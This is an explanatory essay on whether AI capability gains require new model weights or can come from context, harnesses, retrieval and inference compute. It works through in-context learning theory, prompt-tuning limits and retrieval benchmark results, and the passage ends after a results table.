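# Do AI capability gains require new model weights, or can added information supply them?

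## What can be changed to make an AI system better at a task?

A large language model produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Claude Code run on these models. Developers can improve such a system by training the model further, which changes the numbers inside it, called weights. They can also leave the weights alone and change the documents the model receives, its notes from earlier work, the tools it can use, or the amount of computation used for each answer. People disagree about how far a system can improve without further training. If real gains require new weights, users have to wait for a handful of companies to release new models; if not, anyone with good documents and a little code can produce some of those gains.

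Suppose a small company publishes a programming library called Tarn, a package of ready-made code for planning delivery routes that other programs can call by name. It comes out a month after an AI model finished training. Most of Tarn does what older route-planning libraries do, under different names. But one part accepts only reversible programs, in which every step can also run backwards, and few programmers have ever written in that style. If a user asks the model to write a program with Tarn and doesn't supply the manual, the model will most likely use function names that would suit an older library, and the program will crash at the first of them. If the user pastes the manual above the request, the model can copy the right names from it.

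### Weights and context

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, treats a language model as a mathematical function. The input is a sequence of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The output is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, for what comes next:

p(next token | θ, c)

Here c is the context, all the text or other input available to the model while it produces an answer, and θ (theta) stands for the weights, the numbers inside the neural network. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of c and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Putting the Tarn manual into c should raise the probability of the correct function names without changing θ. Doing a task better because of examples or information in the context is called in-context learning.

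Training sets the weights, θ. They start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs become useful. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to NeuronFeed. Developers often train a model further on human feedback before releasing it. After release, the weights stay fixed, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them.

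Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Tarn's makers could fine-tune a model on the manual and a few thousand sample programs. If that worked, the model would produce the right names with nothing about Tarn in its context. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. This is still a change of weights, because the added weights are trained. A successor model is a later release with different weights, whether the company trained it from scratch or continued training the old one. Its training data may well include the Tarn manual.

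Context is much easier to change than weights, but much less durable. The context window, the most that a model can take in at once, holds one or two million tokens in several current models, and its contents are lost when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay, compares this to the amnesia of a patient who can't form new memories, because nothing in the context passes into the model's trained knowledge. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that correcting a single fact in the weights means retraining or editing the network, which risks harming its other abilities because the knowledge is spread over billions of numbers. By contrast, if Tarn renames a function, correcting a manual supplied as context takes a one-line edit.

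### The program around the model

A model only returns probabilities, so it cannot open a file or run a test itself. The program around it, called the harness, builds its context, runs its tools, keeps its memory and decides when to stop. *SIA (2026)*, a paper on self-improving agents, calls this program the "scaffold". When the model's output contains a request, in an agreed format, to run the draft Tarn program, the harness runs it, adds the error message to the context and calls the model again.

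De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires a harness to have four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that reach something outside the model; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, such as a test that the program has to pass. Engineers also use "harness" for the software that runs a benchmark and records the scores, which De Macedo treats as separate. The user's own code is not part of the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) excludes the weights, the training data and whatever environment the agent works on.

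The notation in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the harness. At step t the system has a state s_t, which is everything in its context window and its stored memory. The model receives only c(s_t), the part of that state that the harness selects. If the harness drops the page of the Tarn manual on date formats, the model can't use that page to produce its next output.

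We can also change how often the function runs. Inference compute is the computation used while answering, as opposed to during training. A system can generate a long chain of reasoning before it commits to a program, or write ten programs and keep the one that passes the tests. Liu describes two controls for this in current coding agents: a reasoning-effort level and a mode that runs more copies in parallel. Extra reasoning lengthens c, but the model produces the added text itself, so it brings in no outside information about Tarn. Running the ten programs does bring in outside information, because each crash reveals something about the library.

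The changeable parts are the weights, the information in the context, the harness with its tools, and the inference compute. The last three overlap. Liu counts memory and written instructions as part of the harness, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build (2026)* also includes prompts, sampling settings and even the choice of model. Only the weights, θ, are clearly separate, and the common term "post-training" covers methods that change them as well as methods that don't, so it doesn't mean "with the same weights". Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, group prompting, tool use and fine-tuning as "post-training enhancements". The second International AI Safety Report, in the extract reproduced in the blog post *AI Safety (2026)*, attributes recent gains increasingly to "post-training" techniques, which include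 refining a model for specific tasks and letting it use more computation.

### What can go into the context

The Tarn manual is outside knowledge, meaning information that exists in the world and that neither the model nor its user had to work out. A short manual fits entirely in the context. For a long one, the harness can use retrieval, which means searching an outside store and placing the results in the context. A chatbot's web search is also retrieval.

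Another kind of added information is memory, which is saved from the system's earlier steps or sessions and put back into the context later. After failed runs, for example, an agent might save a note that Tarn crashes on dates without a time zone. *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026) describes how memory works in a chatbot. The model itself doesn't retain anything between conversations, so the application stores a user's preferred writing style and inserts it into what the model reads in the next one.

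People can also write guidance for the system, often as a skill file, which is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a harness loads for one kind of task. An experienced Tarn programmer might write, "For reversible code, draft the backward step first, then the forward one, and test them as a pair." Such guidance covers how to do the task rather than facts about it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* observes that an agent can stall because it lacks procedural guidance even when its facts are adequate, or be misled by an outdated document even when its procedures are correct.

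The sorting is rough, because a skill file may have no human author. Zhou and colleagues note that a recurring regularity in an agent's records stops being memory once the harness promotes it to a reusable instruction. The origin of the information still affects what can be concluded from a gain. If an agent gets better at Tarn by filling its own notebook, the system did the learning, but if it gets better because an expert wrote down her method, part of the skill came from her.

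### Facts, scores and abilities

Suppose that, with the manual in context, the model now writes a Tarn program that runs. It must have gained some facts, such as the name of the function that loads a map. Zhou and colleagues describe the change as one from recall to recognition. The model now has to be able to use a fact it reads in the context, and whether its weights contain that fact no longer matters much.

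Performing well on a test is different from having an ability in the full sense, which carries over to tasks that resemble nothing in the manual or the exercises. A model may solve eighteen of twenty Tarn exercises, but if the manual includes worked solutions to near-copies of them, the score mostly measures copying. Training has the same weakness when the exercises have leaked into the training data. Liu draws this contrast for mathematics, where competitions have a fixed syllabus, a guaranteed solution to every problem and a large archive of past papers, while in research a technique that solved one problem often fails on another.

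*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models (2024)* expresses a claim of capability as f|_A ≈ g, meaning that over the set of inputs A, the model f behaves approximately like g, the function that does the task correctly. A test score supports the claim for a narrow A, but an ability that carries over to other inputs requires a wide one. Under this definition, an ability can be partly present, which is probably the usual case. The paper also describes a second definition, under which a model has a capability if some circuit inside the network can carry out the computation, even if that circuit never becomes active. Under the second definition, a good manual may add no capability and only bring out one that the model already has but does not show by default, which researchers call elicitation.

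### Capability of the model or of the system

Every test of a model uses some context and some harness, even if only a bare prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore write a benchmark score as B(M, H), which depends on both the model M and the harness H. They complain that readers variously treat this score as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress, or a property of the working agent, and they argue that only the last interpretation is well defined. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems (2026)* likewise argues that a score cannot be attributed to the weights alone when a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model can accomplish.

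Whether capability gains require new weights depends on which definition of capability we use. If capability means what the whole system does, they don't, because the Tarn manual raised it without any change to the weights. If it means everything the model could output given any possible context, gains require new weights by definition. The model's response to any document was already fixed before the document was written, so adding the document can't raise capability. This second definition isn't useful, because it implies that a model that can only copy already has every ability, since someone could paste in the finished program.

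We can learn something about AI by asking whether capability gains require new weights only if we set two limits. The added information must be something a user could realistically supply (the manual, some examples, a few notes, but never the solution), and the tasks must be ones that this information does not already solve. We can then ask how far the old weights get with that information, and whether new weights get further with the same information.

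### Three positions

One position is that only new weights add ability. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2025) writes, "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box." He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next, who must then play Charlie Parker without practice. He says no notes would be good enough. By this reasoning, the manual for Tarn would correct the function names but leave the model clumsy at reversible code. Patel is less strict than that quote suggests. He grants that a model gets noticeably better at co-writing an essay after he rewrites a paragraph for it, but objects that the improvement is gone by the end of the session. The strict position is also hard to test, because its defenders can always say that a successful manual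 only elicited an ability the model already had. To make it testable, they would have to name in advance a task that no reasonable manual will enable the model to do.

A more moderate view is that context supplies facts and weights supply skill. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* argues that notes and documentation can give a deployed model nearly all the information a particular job requires, but that real gains in intelligence (doing more with less information, or working out what nobody told it) arrive only with the next generation of models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a similar division. According to Windows Central, his "platonic ideal" is a very tiny model with superhuman reasoning, a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool imaginable. On this view, the model with the manual should manage the ordinary part of Tarn, where only names and conventions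 are new, but do badly on the reversible part until a successor arrives. The view's weakness is that facts and skills are hard to separate, since an instruction such as "Draft the backward step first" is know-how that anyone can write in a file.

The boldest position is that a good enough model can acquire almost anything from context. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came close to this view, with qualifications, in a 2026 interview with Patel. Patel had suggested that coding agents made fast progress because a codebase is already a written memory of the job, which other work lacks. Amodei answered that a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas the model reads the code into its context and has what it needs. Later he made the claim more general: "There's real learning that happens in context." But he called that learning a little weaker and more short-term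 than a person's on the job, and he also relied on broad training for much of the model's ability.

Patel and Amodei differ partly over how much experience fits into a context window. Amodei estimated that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. The research group Epoch AI calculates that a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer work, though about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work if text and audio are enough. Tarn is an easy case by that measure, since everything about it is in writing. Even so, the bold position implies a risky prediction about Tarn, that a model that saw almost no reversible code in training should become competent at it from the manual, some worked examples and a log of its own failures, without any change to θ.

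## How does a model with fixed weights learn from its context?

A model with the manual in its context can use the right function names in a Tarn program even though its weights haven't changed. Almost all current language models are transformers, which can do this because of an operation called attention. The formula for attention is public and undisputed, but researchers disagree about what trained networks do with it. In particular, they disagree about whether examples in the context teach a model anything or mostly select something it already learned in training.

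### How later tokens use earlier ones

The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a code for the token's position. An attention layer multiplies the vector at position i by three matrices of trained weights and so obtains three new vectors: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i. Apart from a scaling factor, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, write the result as

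A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_r exp(q_i · k_r)

t_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

The first line turns the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1, and the second mixes the values in those proportions. For example, if two positions score 2 and 0, their shares are about 0.88 and 0.12. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. After the last layer, the network computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the final position.

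Suppose the manual contains the line "to load a map, call open_chart", and the model has just written a comment about loading a map. If training has set the matrices well, the query at that point matches the keys around "open_chart", and the values stored there raise the probability of that name. The matrices contain a general procedure for matching and copying, and don't have to contain anything about Tarn. Researchers have found heads that specialise in this procedure, called induction heads. They locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

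The key-value cache saves the computer from repeating this work. A token in a text-generating model attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same however much text comes after it. The software can therefore store them for every layer and head. To write the next token, the model computes one new query, key and value per head and compares the query with the stored keys. While the model is writing, its only access to the manual is through the cache. The cache holds more than a copy of the text, because from the second layer on, a word's keys and values also reflect the words before it. If the manual defines "backward step" on page 2, the definition can affect the keys and values stored for every later mention. When the software deletes the cache, the model has to process the manual again.

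### Inferring the task

One account treats in-context learning as a guess about which of many familiar tasks the text belongs to. Training text is coherent over long stretches: a biography stays with one person, and a table of capitals doesn't turn into a table of rivers halfway down. To predict such text well, a model has to work out from the first lines what kind of document it is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that the same inference lets a model pick up a task from examples. The model behaves as if it computed

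p(answer | examples, question) = Σ_task p(answer | task, question) × p(task | examples)

A prompt that lists countries with cities could be pairing each country with its largest city or its capital. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for these two tasks. "Japan, Tokyo" fits both, so it doesn't help distinguish them. "Australia, Canberra" fits only the capitals task. If that pair has a probability of 0.9 under the capitals task and 0.01 under the largest-city task (lists contain mistakes), Bayes' rule raises the probability of the capitals task to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.007), or about 97%. The model will then continue "Brazil" with Brasília rather than São Paulo. It used the examples to identify the task, but its knowledge of Brazil's capital came from its weights.

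Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset. Transformers trained on it learned in context, and so did LSTMs, an older kind of network without the transformer's attention, which suggests that coherent training text matters at least as much as the architecture. A later result, reported in the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), bounds the error that comes from not knowing which source produced the text. If the source is one of N candidates, this error is at most log(N)/τ after τ tokens of context. Having a thousand times more candidates therefore adds only about 7 to the numerator, while doubling the context halves the bound.

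The account also implies a limit on what a model can learn from context. Bayes' rule multiplies a task's starting probability by the evidence, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero however many examples follow. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that prompting has some fundamental limits which only a change of weights can overcome, and derives criteria for the tasks that an optimal prompt can reach. If a model's training had left reversible programming with zero probability, the Tarn manual couldn't introduce it. It's hard to know whether this is ever true of a large model, since nobody has a list of the tasks it has learned, and it may be able to combine them.

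It is also unclear whether large language models follow Bayes' rule. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian reasoner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on turning expert knowledge into statistical assumptions, cites evidence that language models violate this requirement. The Bayesian account may still roughly describe how examples affect a model, but limits derived from exact Bayesian inference then apply only roughly.

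### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Bayes' rule describes what a good predictor should output, but not how the layers compute it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that attention can carry out gradient descent, the method that sets the weights during training.

Gradient descent measures the error on some examples and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. Take a model with a single weight W that predicts y = Wx, and two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). Let the error be

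L = ½ Σ (W x_i − y_i)²

The slope of this error with respect to W is Σ (W x_i − y_i) x_i. If W starts at 0, the slope is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2, so the updated model predicts 6 at x = 3.

Now leave the weights alone, put the two pairs into the context and ask for y at x = 3. Von Oswald and colleagues work mostly with linear attention, which drops the exponentials and multiplies each value by the raw comparison of query and key. Let the keys be the inputs 1 and 2, the query 3, and the values the outputs 2 and 4, and let a fixed weight multiply the result by 0.2. The layer then returns

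0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

The answers agree because both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent adds up the products of inputs and outputs and then multiplies the sum by 3, while attention multiplies each product by 3 before adding. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples, so in their notation the step size here would be 0.4.)

The context supplies the two pairs, and the trained matrices supply everything else, including the separation of x from y and the step size. A step of 0.2 is exactly right for these inputs. If the pairs are (2, 4) and (4, 8), the rule is still y = 2x, but the same layer returns 0.2 × (4×2×3 + 8×4×3) = 24 at x = 3 instead of 6. Similarly, in the experiments, the trained layer and gradient descent with a tuned step size got worse together when the inputs were larger than those in training.

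To test whether training finds the constructed weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples. The trained weights matched the constructed ones, up to a correction for scale. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. When x and y arrived as separate tokens, the first layer learned to copy each y next to its x, and the second carried out the gradient step. Standard attention matched the construction less closely. All of these networks were small and trained only on regression problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of how models learn from context. In this setting, at least, the network could work out a rule it had never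 met from the examples in a prompt, because training had given it a method for that kind of rule.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, go further and show that the effect of any context on a transformer is mathematically the same as a change of weights. Consider the feed-forward network that follows an attention layer, and let W be its first matrix of weights. For the current token, attention passes on a vector a when the manual is missing and a different vector a′ when the manual is there. The network would produce the same output without the manual if somebody added this matrix to W:

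ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row and ‖a‖ is its length, which must not be zero. For example, if W, a and a′ are the single numbers 3, 2 and 5, the manual changes the product from 3 × 2 = 6 to 3 × 5 = 15. The formula gives ΔW = 3 × 3 × 2 / 4 = 4.5, and (3 + 4.5) × 2 is also 15.

The matrix ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row, so 2,000 numbers determine the change to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with a million entries. LoRA fine-tuning also adds low-rank matrices, but it adds the same ones for every input, whereas ΔW differs from token to token. For another token with a = 1 and a′ = 3, the formula gives a change of 6, so neither token's change would work for the other. In a full transformer, where each block also adds its input to its output, the equivalent change includes a vector as well as the matrix. No computer makes this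 change, because the model runs as usual with the manual in its context.

The equivalence holds for any prompt, even gibberish, and for any weights, including the random ones of an untrained network, so it can't show that anything useful has happened. Dherin and colleagues also derive a token-by-token form of gradient descent from it, but concede that any series of additions could be written that way. Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which they gave a transformer trained on linear functions a series of examples in its context, and separately fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the same examples. Both procedures reduced the test error in much the same way, and the weight changes equivalent to the context pointed in similar directions to those made by fine-tuning. In a single-layer model, they also fitted one fixed ΔW to up to 100 questions about the same context, and this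 closely approximated the context's effect on new questions.

So a model may have learned something even if its weights stayed fixed. While the manual is in the context, the model applies a different function to the next token, just as it would after a small amount of fine-tuning. Adding context and fine-tuning still differ in which changes they can produce.

### Recognising a task and learning one

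The model already knew the task in the capitals example and only had to recognise it, whereas in the regression problems it had to learn a rule from the pairs. A simple way to tell these cases apart is to put wrong answers into the examples and see whether the model follows them. In a similar test, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in classification examples with random ones, and accuracy fell only slightly (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022). The models evidently needed the examples to see which labels were possible and what the texts looked like, but already knew how to do the task itself, such as telling a good review from a bad one.

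Pan and colleagues (2023) measured recognition and learning separately. To isolate recognition, they used random labels, which leave nothing to learn. To isolate learning, they kept the pairing correct but replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that a word like "positive" could not reveal the task. Even small models showed recognition, which improved little with more examples or more weights, while learning improved with both. Results with random labels are therefore a poor guide to what larger models can do. A similar test for Tarn would swap two function names throughout the manual. A model that only recognises a routing library would write the usual names, while one that learns from the manual would write the swapped ones.

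Recognition can fail too, even when the facts are in the weights. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial language with 256 subjects and eight kinds of fact about each. In the training text, a long string of filler words between the subject and the fact indicated which kind of fact was coming, much as "was built in" indicates a year. The model learned the facts well, but when the researchers removed the filler and gave it bare pairs, the equivalent of "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon", it almost never gave the right answer.

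They next fine-tuned the model on such pairs for half of the subjects, and it became able to complete them for the other half as well. The model had learned the facts about the other half in its original training, and fine-tuning added none. It gave the model a new way to retrieve those facts, by inferring the kind of fact from the other pairs. Fine-tuning on examples with one to five filler words, too few to identify the kind of fact reliably, had the same effect. During fine-tuning, the network also formed a compact internal code for the kind of fact the examples shared.

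Both sides of the dispute can use this result. The model could not recall the facts from any number of example pairs until its weights were changed, so changing the weights improved what it could do with its context. But the original model did recall the facts when the prompt was worded like its training text, which required no new weights. The artificial language also contained no lists of pairs, whereas the web is full of lists and tables, so a large commercial model has presumably been trained on similar text.

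Training can also make a model worse at using its context. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four open models on translation and other tasks, placing a few solved examples before each training item. With randomly chosen examples, the models came to rely more on their weights and eventually gained little even from a closely related example in the context. With only similar examples, the models learned the task less well and tended to copy answers blindly. A mixture of random and similar examples preserved both the ability to learn the task and the ability to use context. Even ordinary fine-tuning, without any examples, left the translation models worse than the original models at using a closely related example. How well a model learns from a manual therefore depends partly on its training, and a successor model could do better or worse at it.

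### What a prefix cannot change

The strictest argument against learning from context comes from the attention formula. Petrov and colleagues (2023) consider a prefix, meaning anything placed before the content the model has to work on. A prefix can be ordinary text or, in prefix-tuning, vectors optimised by training and inserted at every layer. Text is weaker, since every text prompt corresponds to some set of vectors but not the other way round.

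Say that one position in a layer gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4 to two words of the content. Now add a prefix that takes half of the attention. The shares become 0.3 and 0.2, still in the ratio 3 to 2, because the prefix adds a term to the denominator of A_ij and leaves the numerators as they were. If α is the share that goes to a prefix of one vector and v_s is the value of that vector, the output changes from t_i to

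α v_s + (1 − α) t_i

A prefix shifts an attention layer's output in a fixed direction but can't change which parts of the content the layer attends to. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce queries and keys.

Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. When they fine-tuned all its weights to sort in descending order, it reached 85% accuracy on that task. With the best prefix they could train, one vector long, it reached 0%. The network had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and no prefix could reverse that. They trained another model on four tasks mixed at random: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two. The appropriate prefix raised its accuracy on each task from about 25% to between 90% and 98%.

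A larger, 40-layer network had learned the same four tasks. With a prefix of twelve vectors, it could sort the numbers and add one to each, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. On a task that needed a new skill, replacing each number with how often it occurs in the list, it reached 1% with a prefix. In a smaller network, LoRA reached 92% on this counting task with exactly as many trainable numbers as a prefix that scored 0%, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few trainable numbers.

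This fits the moderate view that weights supply skills and context selects and combines them. But the theorem applies only to content that follows the prefix and to attention in the same layer. An ordinary text prompt can't alter the relative attention in the first layer, but it does alter the vectors that reach the second, so it can shift attention there, though less freely than fine-tuning can. The networks in the experiments were tiny compared with any commercial model, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. They also softened their claim that these methods "cannot learn tasks requiring new attention patterns", from the abstract of a workshop version, to "may not be able to" in the April 2024 revision.

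Their theory allows for the regression results, where training had supplied the method and the context supplied only the data. They predicted that models would fail at tasks where no such general method helps, such as translating into a language absent from their training data, even with many sentence pairs in the prompt. CL-bench tests predictions like this on large models, using tasks that depend on knowledge given only in the context.

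### Theorems that some prompt will do

The same three researchers, Petrov, Torr and Bibi, later showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and they gave bounds on the prefix length needed for a desired precision. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the network's depth has to grow in proportion to the sequence length, according to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025). The 2024 result sounds like the opposite of their earlier one, but the two are compatible because the later result holds for some suitable set of weights and a prefix made of vectors. A network with those weights can look up the required output in the prefix without changing its attention to the content. Training on text does not push most companies'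 networks toward such weights.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that there is a strong transformer that can, with the right prompt of vectors, approximate any function whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. But they also showed that, for a given single transformer layer, they could construct datasets that the layer can't memorise with a prompt of any length.

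In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that prompting is Turing-complete, which means that one transformer of finite size can compute anything a computer program can, given a suitable prompt. They constructed such a transformer explicitly, and it runs the prompt as a computer runs a program. For a program that takes t steps, they allow the transformer on the order of t log t steps of written-out reasoning, and its numerical precision has to increase slowly with the size of the computation.

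These positive theorems show that weights can be chosen so that a prompt exists for every function. But a company has already set Tarn's weights by training them on text, and someone has to find a prompt that works with those weights. The theorems don't establish that Tarn's weights are among those that have a prompt for every function.

Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions if it gets the right prompt of vectors. The prompt makes the layer imitate a classical statistical method that answers a question by averaging over stored points, giving nearby points more weight. This result makes universality even weaker evidence of skill, because an untrained layer has no skills to elicit. Everything specific to the function must therefore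 be in the prompt, and whoever computes that prompt must already know the function.

### Prompts that exist and prompts that people can find

Prompts written in words are more restrictive than prompts made of vectors. Petrov and colleagues (2023) show this with a vocabulary of three tokens, where the prompt, the question and the answer are each one token long. There are 27 ways to assign answers to the three questions but only three prompts, so prompting can produce at most three of those assignments, whatever the model's weights are. In a network built for the purpose, a single freely chosen vector can select any of the 27.

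Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, extend the analysis to prompts of many words. They define a task as a finite list of questions with their answers, use one prompt for the whole list, and let the prompt's length grow no faster than some power of the answers' length. Under these conditions, there are lists of questions for which no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers with low error. This doesn't contradict the result from Qiu and colleagues, which uses a specially constructed transformer.

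A prompt's effect also depends on its length. If the answer is long enough compared with the prompt, the prompt hardly affects the average error, because its influence fades as the answer goes on. If the prompt is far longer than the question and the answer, the model gives nearly the same output to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems in some transformers. The theorems don't establish whether a million-token manual is too long for a one-line question, because the lengths at which they take effect depend on the transformer, and Yu and colleagues don't calculate those lengths for any commercial model.

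They also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Anyone can check a proposed prompt by running the model, but no known method of finding one stays practical in the worst case as the task grows. The result concerns worst cases, and people find useful prompts every day. But the boldest reading of the existence theorems assumes that if some prompt works, an engineer with enough patience will find it, and this result rules out that assumption.

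*Unlocking Turing Completeness* (He, 2024) reports that researchers gave Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, a commercial model not designed for universal computation, a prompt of 2,027 rules for replacing symbols. When the software always picked the most probable next token, the model followed the rules exactly, which let it simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program. In principle, then, this model can compute any route that Tarn can, with its weights unchanged. It only has to look up and apply rules many times without error, but somebody else has to write the routing program.

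## Does retrieval give a model new abilities or only more facts?

Retrieval automates part of the work of finding a helpful prompt by picking a few passages from a store of existing text, called a datastore. It can supply facts, but it is harder to settle whether it can also give a model new abilities, because a large datastore also contains worked solutions and explanations of methods.

### How a retrieval system works

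Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, describe a fairly typical retrieval system. They prepared its documents once, before anyone asked a question. They collected 639 million documents, including filtered web pages, educational texts, academic papers, mathematics and code, and split them into 1.9 billion passages of 256 words each. A separate neural network, called an encoder, then turned each passage into a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it.

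The encoder turns the question into a vector too. The software scores a passage by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products. Suppose vectors had only two entries and a question about loading a map in Tarn became (0.6, 0.8). A passage on map files at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a passage on Tarn's licence at (1, 0) would score 0.6, so the software would pick the passage on map files.

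Scoring all 1.9 billion passages exactly would mean keeping more than five terabytes of vectors in memory, so Lyu and colleagues search in two stages. The first stage searches compressed vectors, grouped into clusters, which fit into 456 gigabytes, and returns up to a thousand candidates in under a second. The second stage scores those candidates again with full vectors from a stronger encoder. An optional reranking step uses a language model to rate how helpful each candidate is for the question. This is slower, but because the model processes the question and candidate together, it can detect connections that are missed when their vectors are computed separately.

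Finally, the software puts the best passages, usually three or ten, before the question, with the most relevant one last so that it is closest to the question. The language model then responds as it would to any other prompt.

### Small models with large datastores

An early version looked up single words instead of passages. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built kNN-LM, which stores a model's internal vector for each stretch of text along with the word that came next. To predict a word, it finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one and mixes the words that followed them into the model's own prediction:

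p = λ p_neighbours + (1 − λ) p_model

If the model gives the correct surname a probability of 0.1, the neighbours give it 0.8 and the neighbours' weight λ is 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.275. On Wikipedia text, mixing in the neighbours' predictions lowered the model's perplexity by 2.9 points to 15.79. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. The method helped most with rare patterns such as facts. The neighbours came from the model's own training text, so the datastore contained no new information.

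*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced Retro, a language model that searches a database of 2 trillion tokens. Retro performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of text, with 25 times fewer weights. Borgeaud and colleagues usually trained Retro from scratch to read the retrieved passages through special attention layers, so its performance didn't come only from adding information to a fixed model.

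*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) reports tests of models of several sizes with a public datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. On knowledge-heavy tasks, a small model with the datastore could beat a larger one without it. Preparing text for search takes less compute than training on it, so retrieval gave better results for the same amount of training compute. These gains were in knowledge, whereas earlier studies had found that retrieval didn't help with reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

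### Recall compared with mathematics and science

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of giving Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, a search over public training datasets. Its score rose from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It rose from 48.7% to 56.8% on MATH-500, which has 500 competition math problems, and from 30.6% to 34.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

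Extra inference compute improved the model's mathematics score nearly as much as retrieval did. When Fang and colleagues ran the model several times without retrieval and took its most common answer, it scored 55.9% on MATH-500. Adding retrieval to this voting method raised the score to 64.3%, so the passages must have contributed something that repeated attempts did not.

Lyu and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama models of two sizes. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and MMLU Pro is a harder version with ten options per question. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

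| Test | 8B alone | 8B with retrieval | 70B alone | 70B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 60.2 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA, physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |

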